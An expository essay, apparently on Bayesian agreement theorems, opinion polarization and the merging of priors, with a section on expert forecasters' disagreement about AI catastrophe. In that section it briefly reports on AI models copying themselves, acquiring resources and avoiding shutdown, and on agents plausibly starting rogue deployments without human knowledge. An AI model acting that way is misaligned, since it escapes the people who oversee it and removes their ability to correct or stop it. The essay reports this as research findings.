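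Ben's score − Ann's score = average of (Ben's opinion − Ann's opinion)².

As long as they still differ by more than ε with probability δ or more, the right-hand side is more than δε², so each message raises the score by at least that much. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and so does the score, so it can rise by δε² at most 1/(δε²) times. This limit doesn't depend on how much Ann knows. In the dialogue about the nine numbers, the score goes from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27 and then stops rising.

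The messages can also be crude. Aaronson imagines an onlooker who hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence. Ann and Ben can both calculate the onlooker's opinion, and each says only whether their own is higher, lower or about the same. The number of messages needed still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), however much Ann and Ben know.

The guarantee is limited by δ, because the unlucky cases are improbable only according to the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, Ann and Ben may well end up in one of those cases and remain far apart. Aaronson conjectures that in some problems, coming close in *every* state would take a conversation whose length grows with how much they know.

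Working out what each message implies is harder than sending it. Aaronson gives a way to do this by random sampling, and the running time doesn't depend on how much the agents know. However, it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), where ε is the largest gap allowed between the agents' estimates and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding that gap. If they want to come within 10 percentage points with probability 90%, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion. Aaronson admits that the procedure is not practical.

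Actual arguments differ from these dialogues. Suppose Ben says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050. Ann takes his estimate into account and replies that she puts the chance at 90%. A result by the economist Robin Hanson implies that she should now expect Ben's next answer to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 15%. Hardly anybody in an actual argument expects the other person's next estimate to match their own on average. So people either lack a common prior or don't regard each other as honest Bayesians, and quite possibly both.

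The blog post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* concludes that the theorem matters less in practice than its reputation suggests. To learn from Ben's number, Ann has to know exactly what number he would have stated in every state, and Ben has to know that she knows this. A single mistake invalidates everything that follows. It would be much easier for them to tell each other their evidence, and then the theorem would hardly be needed to explain why they agree. Two honest people with a common prior can reasonably go on disagreeing until they finish the exchange, which they may never have time to do.

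*Aumann-agreement is common* replies that people do this constantly without noticing. Its main example is a holiday in Norway, during which the travelers believed a ferry company about its sailing times, a museum about a man who fell off a raft, and somebody who told them that floods had closed the railway to Bergen. Before each conversation, the two sides gave very different probabilities to the same event, and one sentence ended the difference. According to the essay, people use the word "disagreement" only for the exceptions, where they don't trust each other.

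This is a good point about testimony, but in nearly all of these examples one side knew the answer and the other had no idea, so nobody had to infer anything complicated from a number. We can learn little from them about two experts who each hold half the evidence. Trust also spreads mistakes. The travelers, for example, had first believed the railway's own website, which kept offering seats on the closed line.

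### When common knowledge is only approximate

Common knowledge requires certainty at every one of infinitely many levels, and people rarely have that. The theorem is still relevant to them because the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that it doesn't break down when people have slightly less than common knowledge. Zvika Neeman later sharpened their result.

One version of the agreement theorem replaces knowledge with *p-belief*, which means giving something a probability of at least p. An event is *common p-belief* when everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. As Pacuit and Yang state the theorem, if two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, then the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

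Suppose a speaker in a noisy hall reads out Ann's and Ben's settled opinions. Both hear the announcement, and each thinks it 98% likely that the other heard it too. Their opinions can then differ by at most two percentage points.

The proof follows Aumann's. Let C be the event that the posteriors are common p-belief, and let c be the prior probability of the disputed event given C. Ann's posterior is an average over all the cells in which she gives C a probability of at least p. C makes up at least a share p of those cells, and the disputed event's probability in the remainder is between 0 and 1, so her posterior lies between pc and pc + (1 − p). Ben's lies in the same interval, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

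Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, extend this to continuous quantities such as temperatures, where any exact value usually has probability zero. They measure how far a situation falls short of common knowledge with two numbers. There must be some event B that each person can almost recognize, with an error of at most a fraction δ of B's own probability. And when B happens, the posteriors must have their stated values except in a fraction ε of cases. If δ and ε are small enough, the posteriors differ by at most

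(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

With both errors at 1%, that is about three percentage points. Their theorem also covers people who know each other's opinions only roughly. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability lies in one range and Ben's in another, the ranges must overlap. For example, it can't be common knowledge that Ann's probability is above 70% and Ben's is below 60%.

They also consider two people who talk for ever over a noisy line. If the error in each message has a variance of at most ε, the average squared difference between their final opinions about a quantity X is at most 2√(ε × the variance of X). This bound is fairly weak. For a claim that starts at 50%, errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point still allow final opinions that typically differ by ten points. The bound is loose partly because it assumes nothing about the noise except its size. If the errors were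 independent and averaged zero, the two people could average them out by repeating their messages.

### Four assumptions behind the proof

Scientists who have argued in print for decades know one another's opinions very well, and so do jurors at the end of a long trial. Many of them still disagree, and they don't seem irrational. Some economists conclude that rational people must have different priors, since Aumann's theorem would otherwise forbid this. The philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, answers that the conclusion doesn't follow. Aumann's proof takes for granted that several further things are common knowledge:

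- which prior the two people share;
- that both update by Bayes' rule;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that both update only on truths.

Lederman shows that each of these matters. In his examples, two people share a prior and update correctly on true information. They lack only common knowledge of these facts, yet they openly disagree.

Two people who share a prior can have common knowledge that they disagree if it isn't common knowledge which prior they share. In one of Lederman's examples, Evens and Odds each give the probability that a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns only whether the number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, always gives the six numbers equal prior probability, and so always says 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first case he has the same prior as Evens and says 1/3. In the second he has a different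 prior, which makes 5 four times as probable as any other number, so he again says 1/3 (with Evens's prior he would say 2/3). It is therefore common knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3. If the number is 1, they share a prior and Odds knows it, but he can't be sure that Evens knows it. In another of Lederman's examples, it is common knowledge that two people share a prior, but not *which* prior, and one says 2/3 while the other says 1/2.

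Defenders of the theorem can reply that ideally rational people would work out the correct prior by reasoning alone and would all know that the others had done so. Lederman doubts this, because the correct prior may depend on physical facts that nobody can discover by reasoning, and even if it doesn't, a rational person can be unsure of a difficult mathematical truth. Defenders can also say that what Lederman calls a varying prior is really a posterior formed from some earlier prior. The dispute then becomes one about where priors come from.

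The argument assumes common knowledge that both people use Bayes' rule. Suppose Arnheim and Diotima know that they both give the numbers 1 to 6 equal prior probability, and they ask whether the number is 1 or 6. Arnheim learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, so he says 1/3 either way. Diotima learns only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. In the first case she correctly says 1/2, but in the second she would wrongly say 1/2 instead of 1/4. If the number is 1, she makes no mistake, but Arnheim can't tell, because he would hear the same answer either way. Lederman concedes most of this case to the defenders, since it can't arise if people commonly know that they are all rational and being rational includes following Bayes' rule.

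Defenders can also point out that the doubts behind disagreements of this sort limit their size. The argument for the 1 − p limit still works if it is common p-belief that both people are correctly updating one particular prior, and each knows whether he or she is doing so. For Evens and Odds, and for Arnheim and Diotima, p is only 2/3, which allows a gap of up to 33 percentage points. The actual gap is 17. If colleagues were 99% confident in each other at every level, such doubts could account for a gap of at most one point.

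Aumann's proof assumes that people know what they know. Suppose Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and can't detect differences of less than 0.6 centimeters in height or width. The rectangle was chosen by rolling an eight-sided die. Six of the outcomes each pick a different rectangle, and in the other two a card tells her that the rectangle is one of two sizes. Whatever the die shows, she gives a probability of 1/2 that it picked one of the extreme sizes. Walter, who sees nothing, says 5/8, because five of the eight outcomes count as extreme. Aumann's proof fails here because the sets of outcomes Clarisse considers possible overlap. If the rectangle is 10 × 10, it could be 10.5 × 10.5 for all she knows, but if it were 10.5 × 10.5, she would consider more outcomes possible. Averaging over her sets would therefore count some rectangles more than once.

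A defender can answer that a perfect reasoner would learn from this. If Clarisse noticed that she was considering only two sizes, she could infer that she wasn't looking at the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, and her cells would soon stop overlapping. Lederman replies that Clarisse herself needn't have this blind spot. When she sees the card, she knows exactly what she knows. It is enough that Walter isn't sure whether people always know exactly what they know, which seems reasonable because that is a question for psychologists.

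**That both update only on truths.** This is the most familiar case. Yes and Maybe start with the same prior, say 50%, on a claim that is in fact true. Yes becomes certain of it, and would have become certain even if it were false. Maybe stays at 50% and thinks that Yes could be wrong. Neither believes anything false, and each knows what the other thinks, but they still disagree.

The philosopher John Collins defends the theorem with Reflection, the principle that if you are sure you will later have a particular probability for a claim, you should have that probability now. Yes could foresee becoming certain, so by this principle Yes should have been certain from the start, and the two would then have had different priors. Lederman answers that Reflection holds only for people who are sure they will learn nothing false. If you know that a hypnotist will convince you tonight that you are Napoleon,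 you have no reason to believe it this afternoon.

Defenders of the theorem can still insist that only truths count as evidence, and that fully rational people all know this about one another's evidence. The theorem then holds again, but only for people who are certain that the person they are arguing with has made no mistake.

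## The case that reasonable disagreement can last and even grow

In Lederman's examples, people with a common prior disagree because they have doubts about each other. Nielsen and Stewart's result doesn't depend on such doubts. Agents who start with different priors, see exactly the same evidence and update correctly by Bayes' rule can still end up further apart than they began.

Nielsen and Stewart argue against what they call the optimistic thesis about learning, which holds that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. Mediators and activists often seem to assume it, as do philosophers who say that when an equally well-informed person disagrees with you, you have probably misread the evidence and should be less confident. If the thesis is false, the other person may instead have started from a different prior.

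The two philosophers also prove what they call the Consensus-or-Polarization Law, a theorem about unlimited evidence. But actual arguments rest on finite evidence, and a few small examples are enough to make their case there.

### News that moves two experts apart

Four candidates are running for office. Adams and Baker belong to the Blue party, and Clark and Davis belong to the Green party. Two polling experts, Erin and Frank, each estimate every candidate's probability of winning the general election. Both experts then learn that Adams and Clark have won their parties' primaries.

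| | Adams (Blue) | Baker (Blue) | Clark (Green) | Davis (Green) | Blue party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin before | 2/12 | 3/12 | 4/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| Frank before | 6/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| Erin after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Frank after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Erin and Frank each rule out Baker and Davis and scale up the other two probabilities in proportion. The model leaves out anything else they might learn from the primaries, such as how popular the winners are. Erin thinks the Blues have picked their weaker candidate and the Greens their stronger one, so her probability of a Blue victory falls from 5/12 to 1/3. Frank thought Adams was the strongest of the four, so his probability rises from 7/12 to 2/3. The gap between them has doubled, although neither began with an extreme opinion.

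### The condition for polarization

In Nielsen and Stewart's definition, evidence polarizes two agents about a claim if it lowers the probability of the agent who started lower and raises that of the agent who started higher. The agents may also start level. They give an exact condition for this:

*Suppose neither agent is certain about the claim. Then the evidence polarizes them if and only if its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the agent who started lower and above 1 for the agent who started higher.*

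The proof starts from Bayes' rule, by which an agent's odds fall when the ratio is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. Probabilities move in the same direction as odds, so the agents move apart exactly when the condition holds.

Erin thinks the news about the primaries had a 2/5 chance of arriving if the Blues are going to win and a 4/7 chance if they aren't, so her likelihood ratio is 7/10. Frank puts these chances at 6/7 and 3/5, so his ratio is 10/7. Multiplying Erin's prior odds of 5/7 by 7/10 gives odds of 1/2, which is a final probability of 1/3. Multiplying Frank's prior odds of 7/5 by 10/7 gives odds of 2, which is a final probability of 2/3.

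No inspection report could therefore have polarized Alice and Bob about the dam, because they agreed on every report's likelihood ratio. Erin and Frank are more like the two detectives in the murder puzzle. They agree on what the news means for each candidate, but one thinks a Blues win would most likely be a win for Baker, and the other thinks it would most likely be a win for Adams. The condition also covers any finite body of evidence, since an agent can treat all of it as one observation.

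A gap can widen without polarization in this sense if both agents move in the same direction but one moves further at first. Suppose one doctor puts the odds that a patient has a rare disease at 1 to 1,000 and another puts them at 1 to 10. They agree that a test is positive for everyone who has the disease and for 1% of those who don't. A positive result raises the first doctor's probability from 0.1% to 9% and the second's from 9% to 91%, so the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 82. A second, independent positive result raises them to 91% and 99.9%, and the gap shrinks back to 9 points.

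### A coin toss that ends an agreement

In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, agents start in perfect agreement. To illustrate, suppose two art dealers are offered a ticket that pays out if a painting is genuine and a fair coin lands heads, or if the painting is a forgery and the coin lands tails. Gina gives the painting a 10% chance of being genuine, and Hugo gives it 90%. Both give the ticket a 50% chance of paying out, because the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails whether or not the painting is genuine.

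The coin lands heads. The ticket now pays only if the painting is genuine, so Gina's probability that it pays drops to 10% and Hugo's rises to 90%. Tails would have reversed these figures. The dealers knew before the toss that either result would end their agreement about the ticket.

The toss created no new disagreement about the world. Gina and Hugo were already 80 points apart about the painting, and the ticket hid this until the coin landed. The example does show that two people who give the same number may give very different ones after learning a single irrelevant fact.

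Statisticians already knew this example in another form. Suppose one person can say only that the chance for the painting is somewhere between 10% and 90%. This person starts with exactly 50% for the ticket, but after the toss can say only that its chance is between 10% and 90%. This is called *dilation*, and some philosophers consider it a reason not to represent opinions by ranges. It is less troubling when it happens between two people who each have a precise opinion and good reasons for changing it.

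If Gina had been certain that the painting was a forgery and Hugo certain that it was genuine, the toss would have moved their opinions about the ticket from 50% each to 0% and 100%. That disagreement would be permanent, even though both had started with a moderate opinion.

### One question, or opinions as a whole

Two people can polarize about a single claim without their opinions moving apart overall. In the election example, the total variation distance between Erin and Frank is 1/3 both before and after the news. Nielsen and Stewart then change Erin's prior to 1/4 for Adams, 1/8 for Baker, 1/2 for Clark and 1/8 for Davis. The same news now raises the total variation distance from 7/24 to 1/3. But if Erin starts with 10%, 35%, 20% and 35%, and Frank with 50%, 5%, 25% and 20%, the news brings their opinions closer overall, even though they move further apart about the parties.

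| Priors | Gap about the Blue party | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17 points → 33 points | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Nielsen and Stewart's variant | 21 points → 33 points | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Third set of priors | 10 points → 33 points | 0.45 → 0.33 |

Total variation distance can also grow without the agents moving in opposite directions on any claim, as the doctors' did after the first test. Nielsen and Stewart found no simple condition for this distance to grow, and they leave the problem open.

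The combination in the last row of the table may be common. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which agents hold many connected beliefs, including beliefs about which sources are reliable. The agents agree on how the beliefs are connected and on how reliable the shared evidence is. As evidence comes in, their opinions grow closer overall but can move further apart on the one or two questions everybody is arguing about.

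### What people do with mixed evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), reports the classic experiment on polarization in people. The researchers recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and believed that it deters murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it does. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighboring states in which only one state had it. For half the students, the researchers swapped which method led to which finding.

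Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was the better one, whichever method it used. At the end, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Nielsen and Stewart quote the psychologists Ross and Anderson, who wrote in 1982 that such behavior stands "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

Later experiments make the finding look weaker. Miller, McHoskey, Bane and Dowd (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarization when they asked students how much their views had changed, but not when they compared the students' ratings from before and after. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and randomly assigned what each person read. On average, people on both sides moved toward the evidence they had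 read. These designs are better because people are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed. So polarization is probably not the usual response to mixed evidence, even on a subject as heated as the death penalty.

When polarization does happen, it need not be irrational, as Jern, Chang and Kemp conclude in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). They reanalyzed several earlier experiments, including the one on the death penalty. They drew up networks of beliefs in which the evidence depends on both the disputed claim and another factor. In some of these networks, two people who disagree about the other factor should move their beliefs about the claim in opposite directions when they see the same evidence.

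For example, suppose a supporter of the death penalty suspects that researchers lean against it, so that a study reports deterrence only 40% of the time when the effect is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. Two such studies will reach opposite conclusions with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the penalty deters and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it doesn't. To someone who is sure of this bias, a split is evidence for deterrence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. For an opponent who is sure of the opposite bias, the ratio is the inverse, 0.375. If each is only 75% confident of the bias they suspect and gives the other 25% to the opposite bias, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.63. A supporter who began at 70% should then rise to 79%, and an opponent who began at 30% should fall to 21%.

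This explanation still holds when the methods are swapped, because the suspicion depends on a study's conclusion and not on its method. But it shows only that a faultless Bayesian could have reacted as the students did. Lord, Ross and Lepper didn't establish beforehand what each student believed about bias among researchers, so nobody can tell how many students had such a reason.

Polls outside the laboratory are even harder to interpret. Freeborn and colleagues open with the September 2018 US Senate hearing at which Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of sexual assault, testified. Beforehand, 32% of Americans believed her, 26% believed him and 42% were unsure. Days later, 45% believed her, 33% believed him and 22% were unsure. By then, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Many undecided people had taken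 sides, largely along party lines. But these totals don't show how individuals changed their minds, and Americans had heard several days of partisan commentary as well as the testimony.

Freeborn and colleagues also studied about 3,000 discussions on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were associated with more changes of mind, and replies that attacked the other person's arguments were associated with fewer. A pure Bayesian would care about politeness only as a clue to reliability, so some human disagreement surely persists for reasons unrelated to priors.

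### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding test. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 well-informed people to work out together why they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

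The 11 "skeptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Participants read, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

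| Median probability of catastrophe | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The ratio between the two sides' median odds fell from 333 to about 208. This narrowing overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

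The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them together. The best one asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Yael and Blake (aliases) put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9% and 0.2%. If the answer is yes, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so they will disagree more. If it is no, Yael will come down to 19.4%. Weighting the two outcomes by a compromise between their probabilities of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

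Yael can't expect even that much. A Bayesian's expected future opinion always equals the present one, so Yael expects the rises and falls to cancel out. The expected narrowing comes from giving weight to Blake's belief that a yes is less likely than Yael thinks.

The answers to some questions would probably widen the gap. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Most skeptics wouldn't change their forecasts in response, while the concerned participants would become much less worried if the researchers did this and somewhat more worried if they didn't. Since both sides thought the researchers probably wouldn't, the expected result is more disagreement. Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

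A question about economic growth gives the clearest example of the likelihood-ratio condition. Participants were asked how they would respond if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said they would think catastrophe more likely, eight less likely and four neither. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Both camps included people who would think catastrophe more likely and people who would think it less likely, so the news would move some pairs further apart and bring others closer together.

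Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The disagreement stemmed from a dispute about method. The skeptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

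Most of the project's questions run until 2030, but METR has already reported something close to the subject of the best one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside leading companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. That should worry both camps, but it falls short of the three abilities in the question.

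The Forecasting Research Institute held an earlier and larger tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its questions have also been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

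Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities for the four outcomes favors the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true figure is much lower, because the outcomes are far from independent, since one general advance led to all of them. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic about green technology. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. These results should change people's minds about the speed of AI progress, but they are only weak evidence about who is right about catastrophe.

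Eight weeks of discussion may be a weak treatment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had done joint research with their opponents, about 34% said at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually collected new data together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments about data they already had.

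### Could more evidence settle the background beliefs?

Defenders of the optimistic thesis can reply that the disagreement in each of these cases depends on a background belief, and that evidence about that belief would end the disagreement. Erin and Frank disagree about how strong Adams is, which a few good polls would show. Gina and Hugo need a laboratory to examine the painting. A laboratory report as strong as the first report on the dam would leave them less than a point apart, as the dam report left Alice and Bob.

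The reply also works for the death penalty example, where we can calculate how much evidence is needed. The opponent thinks the most likely explanation is that the penalty doesn't deter and researchers lean in its favor, in which case 60% of studies will report deterrence. The supporter thinks the most likely explanation is that it does deter and researchers lean against it, in which case 40% will. Telling these explanations apart is like telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that does so 40% of the time. If the supporter is right, the opponent starts with odds of 7 to 1 against the supporter's explanation, and it should take about 24 independent studies to bring those odds to even, compared with the two the students saw.

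There is some evidence that people respond when somebody addresses their particular reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which an evidence-based conversation with an AI system, tailored to the person's beliefs, durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence.

So the reply refutes the claim that these examples show shared evidence to be useless, but it doesn't rescue the thesis itself. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, people only ever have finitely many observations, so a defender who appeals to evidence not yet seen concedes that two people can be rational and polarized today. The missing evidence may also arrive too late. The AI forecasters could settle their dispute by waiting until 2100, but anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to act before then.

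More evidence also doesn't help if the agents are certain of opposite background beliefs, or if both stories predict the same observations. If a bias in favor of the death penalty would produce reports of deterrence only 40% of the time when there was none, the opponent's story would fit the studies exactly as well as the supporter's, no matter how many studies there were. The AI forecasters' dispute about method may be partly like this, because it is about which arguments and whose judgment to trust, and each side would use its own answer to interpret whatever happens next.

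## How much must two priors agree at the start?

A few good polls would bring Erin and Frank close to agreement, but no finite amount of evidence guarantees agreement in general. Under the merging theorem, both agents can expect to agree in the long run, but only if absolute continuity holds in both directions, meaning that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. Defenders of the theorem treat this condition as a ban on dogmatism, which sounds mild. Critics think the condition already assumes most of the agreement that the theorem was supposed to produce.

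### Why nobody can keep a completely open mind

When there are finitely many possibilities, a person can keep an open mind by giving each one a positive probability. Any two people who do this for the roll of a die satisfy absolute continuity. Nobody can do it for an endless series of coin tosses, which has uncountably many possible outcomes, meaning that not even an infinite list could include them all. At most ten sequences can each have a probability of 10% or more, at most a thousand can each have 0.1% or more, and so on, so the sequences with positive probability can be listed. Every prior therefore gives nearly all the sequences a probability of zero.

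The same arithmetic applies to events that people might argue about. For every number between 0 and 1, there is the event that heads will make up exactly that share of the tosses in the long run. These events exclude one another, so every prior gives nearly all of them probability zero. Whatever prior Alice chooses, Bob could be certain of a bias that she has ruled out. Nielsen and Stewart note more generally that in large enough spaces, no prior has all others absolutely continuous with respect to it. So nobody can follow the advice to rule nothing out, and anyone who recommends absolute continuity has to say which other priors they mean.

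Miller and Sanchirico (1996) point out in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that the finite case is a poor guide here. The prior that makes all eight sequences of three tosses equally likely seems the most open-minded. But extending that prior to endless tosses gives Carol's prior, and nothing she sees will ever change her forecast.

### Bets that both sides are sure to win

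Miller and Sanchirico prove the merging theorem in a way that shows what absolute continuity excludes. Suppose Carol meets Ivan, who is sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. They agree that Carol will pay Ivan $9 for every head and Ivan will pay Carol $11 for every tail. Their expected profits per toss are

Carol: 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1
Ivan: 0.6 × $9 − 0.4 × $11 = $1.

By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of a dollar per toss in the long run, but they can't both be right. Ivan gives probability 1 to an event that Carol gives probability 0, so absolute continuity fails.

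The same thing happens whenever opinions fail to merge. A gap of at least some fixed size, say 10 percentage points, must then keep recurring. Each time it does, the agents bet against each other on the event they disagree about, with stakes that give each an expected profit of a dollar, and they settle that bet before making another. Because the gap is at least 10 points, neither ever has to risk more than $20. Each agent is therefore certain of averaging a dollar of profit per bet over infinitely many bets. But one agent's profit is the other's loss, so a disagreement that never ends always makes each agent certain of something the other gives probability zero. Absolute continuity rules this out from the start.

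Miller and Sanchirico conclude that absolute continuity is "the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence". This is less damaging than it sounds, because any condition that is both necessary and sufficient for merging is in some sense equivalent to it. The condition needs to be one that two people can check without already knowing that they will agree. For coin tosses, they can check it by comparing their priors over the coin's bias. Miller and Sanchirico concede in a note that absolute continuity is reasonable for independent observations governed by finitely many parameters. Outside such models, it is hard to say what in a person's behavior would show that the condition holds.

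### Two priors drawn at random

In a later paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico ask what happens if we pick two priors at random. They picture the possible sequences of tosses as paths through an endlessly branching tree. Each branching point stands for one finite record of tosses, and a prior is a list of the probabilities of heads at every point. Any such list makes a coherent prior. Drawing a prior at random means drawing all these probabilities at random.

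They prove that if the probabilities vary enough along every path, two priors drawn independently will almost surely never merge, even weakly. Both agents will give probability zero to their forecasts of the next toss ever coming together. Each will also be certain of something to which the other gives probability zero. Two kinds of variation are enough, and the paper has an example of each:

- Everybody is sure of some fixed bias, and these biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two people have no chance of being sure of the same one.
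- At every branching point, a separate fair coin decides whether a person's probability for heads is 1/3 or 2/3. Two people will disagree at about half the points they reach, for ever.

Nobody in either population learns from the tosses. People of the first kind never change their forecast, and people of the second kind treat earlier tosses as uninformative about later ones. If everyone instead resembled QuantEcon's skeptic and optimist, who spread their priors over all possible biases in different ways, everyone's forecast would approach the observed share of heads. The variation would then disappear, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem shows that Bayes' rule doesn't produce agreement by itself, which was Miller and Sanchirico's main point. They recommend using evidence about how people actually think to restrict priors. But the theorem doesn't show that agreement is rare among the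 priors people hold.

### Consensus or polarization

Absolute continuity can hold to a degree. Relative to any prior Q, a prior P splits into two parts,

A prior P can be written as a weighted sum of two probability distributions, defined relative to another prior Q. The first has weight δ and is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The second has weight 1 − δ and assigns probability one to an event to which Q assigns probability zero.

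Suppose both agents see the same endless evidence, and it eventually settles every question they consider. Nielsen and Stewart's Consensus-or-Polarization Law then states:

*If Q gives positive probability to every finite body of evidence to which P does, the agent with prior P gives probability δ to merging and probability 1 − δ to polarizing in the limit, meaning that the total variation distance goes to 1.*

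Dan gives a 25% chance to Carol's view that the coin is fair, so his δ is 0.25. He therefore gives polarization a 75% chance, and he gives no chance to the distance settling at a value such as 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever.

The law weakens the merging theorem's assumption by requiring absolute continuity only for events that a finite amount of evidence can settle, and not for events about, for example, the long-run share of heads. Nielsen and Stewart consider this a small change. Because it removes the guarantee of consensus, they regard the guarantee as an artifact of a strong assumption that nobody has justified.

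Under this law, if Dan gave the biased coin only one chance in a million, he would assign probability 99.9999% to merging with Carol. A small violation of absolute continuity therefore creates only a small chance of permanent disagreement, at least in that agent's opinion. But Bayes' rule doesn't require δ to be close to 1, and for Carol and Ivan it is 0.

Savage's own axioms allow an infinite list of mutually exclusive events to have a total probability different from the sum of their separate probabilities, which most of probability theory forbids. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that the merging theorem can then fail even when absolute continuity holds. For instance, two priors may agree about every finite record of observations but disagree about infinite ones. An agent who averages the two has an opinion compatible with both, but no observation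 can favor either prior over the other.

An agent can also go wrong without having ruled out anything close to the truth. In a 1986 example by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, a statistician measures a fixed quantity many times, with random errors that are symmetric around zero. The statistician has a bell-shaped prior for the quantity and a standard, very flexible prior for the distribution of the errors. For some error distributions, the posterior keeps swinging between two wrong values, one too high and one too low. A colleague who knew the error distribution would find the right value from the same measurements. The merging theorem still holds, because the statistician's prior gives those exact error distributions probability zero, although it gives positive probability to every region around them.

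### Communities that share a model

Defenders can reply that people who work together rarely have arbitrary priors. The philosopher John Earman has suggested that scientists' decisions about what to give zero probability help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this comes close to begging the question. If we define a community as people whose priors satisfy absolute continuity, we can't then ask whether real communities satisfy it.

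Two pollsters who both treat a survey as a random sample will come to agree about the candidates, whatever they thought at first, but a pollster and someone who is sure the survey is rigged may never agree. They could fix this if each gave the other's model even a small probability, but each would have to know what the other's model was.

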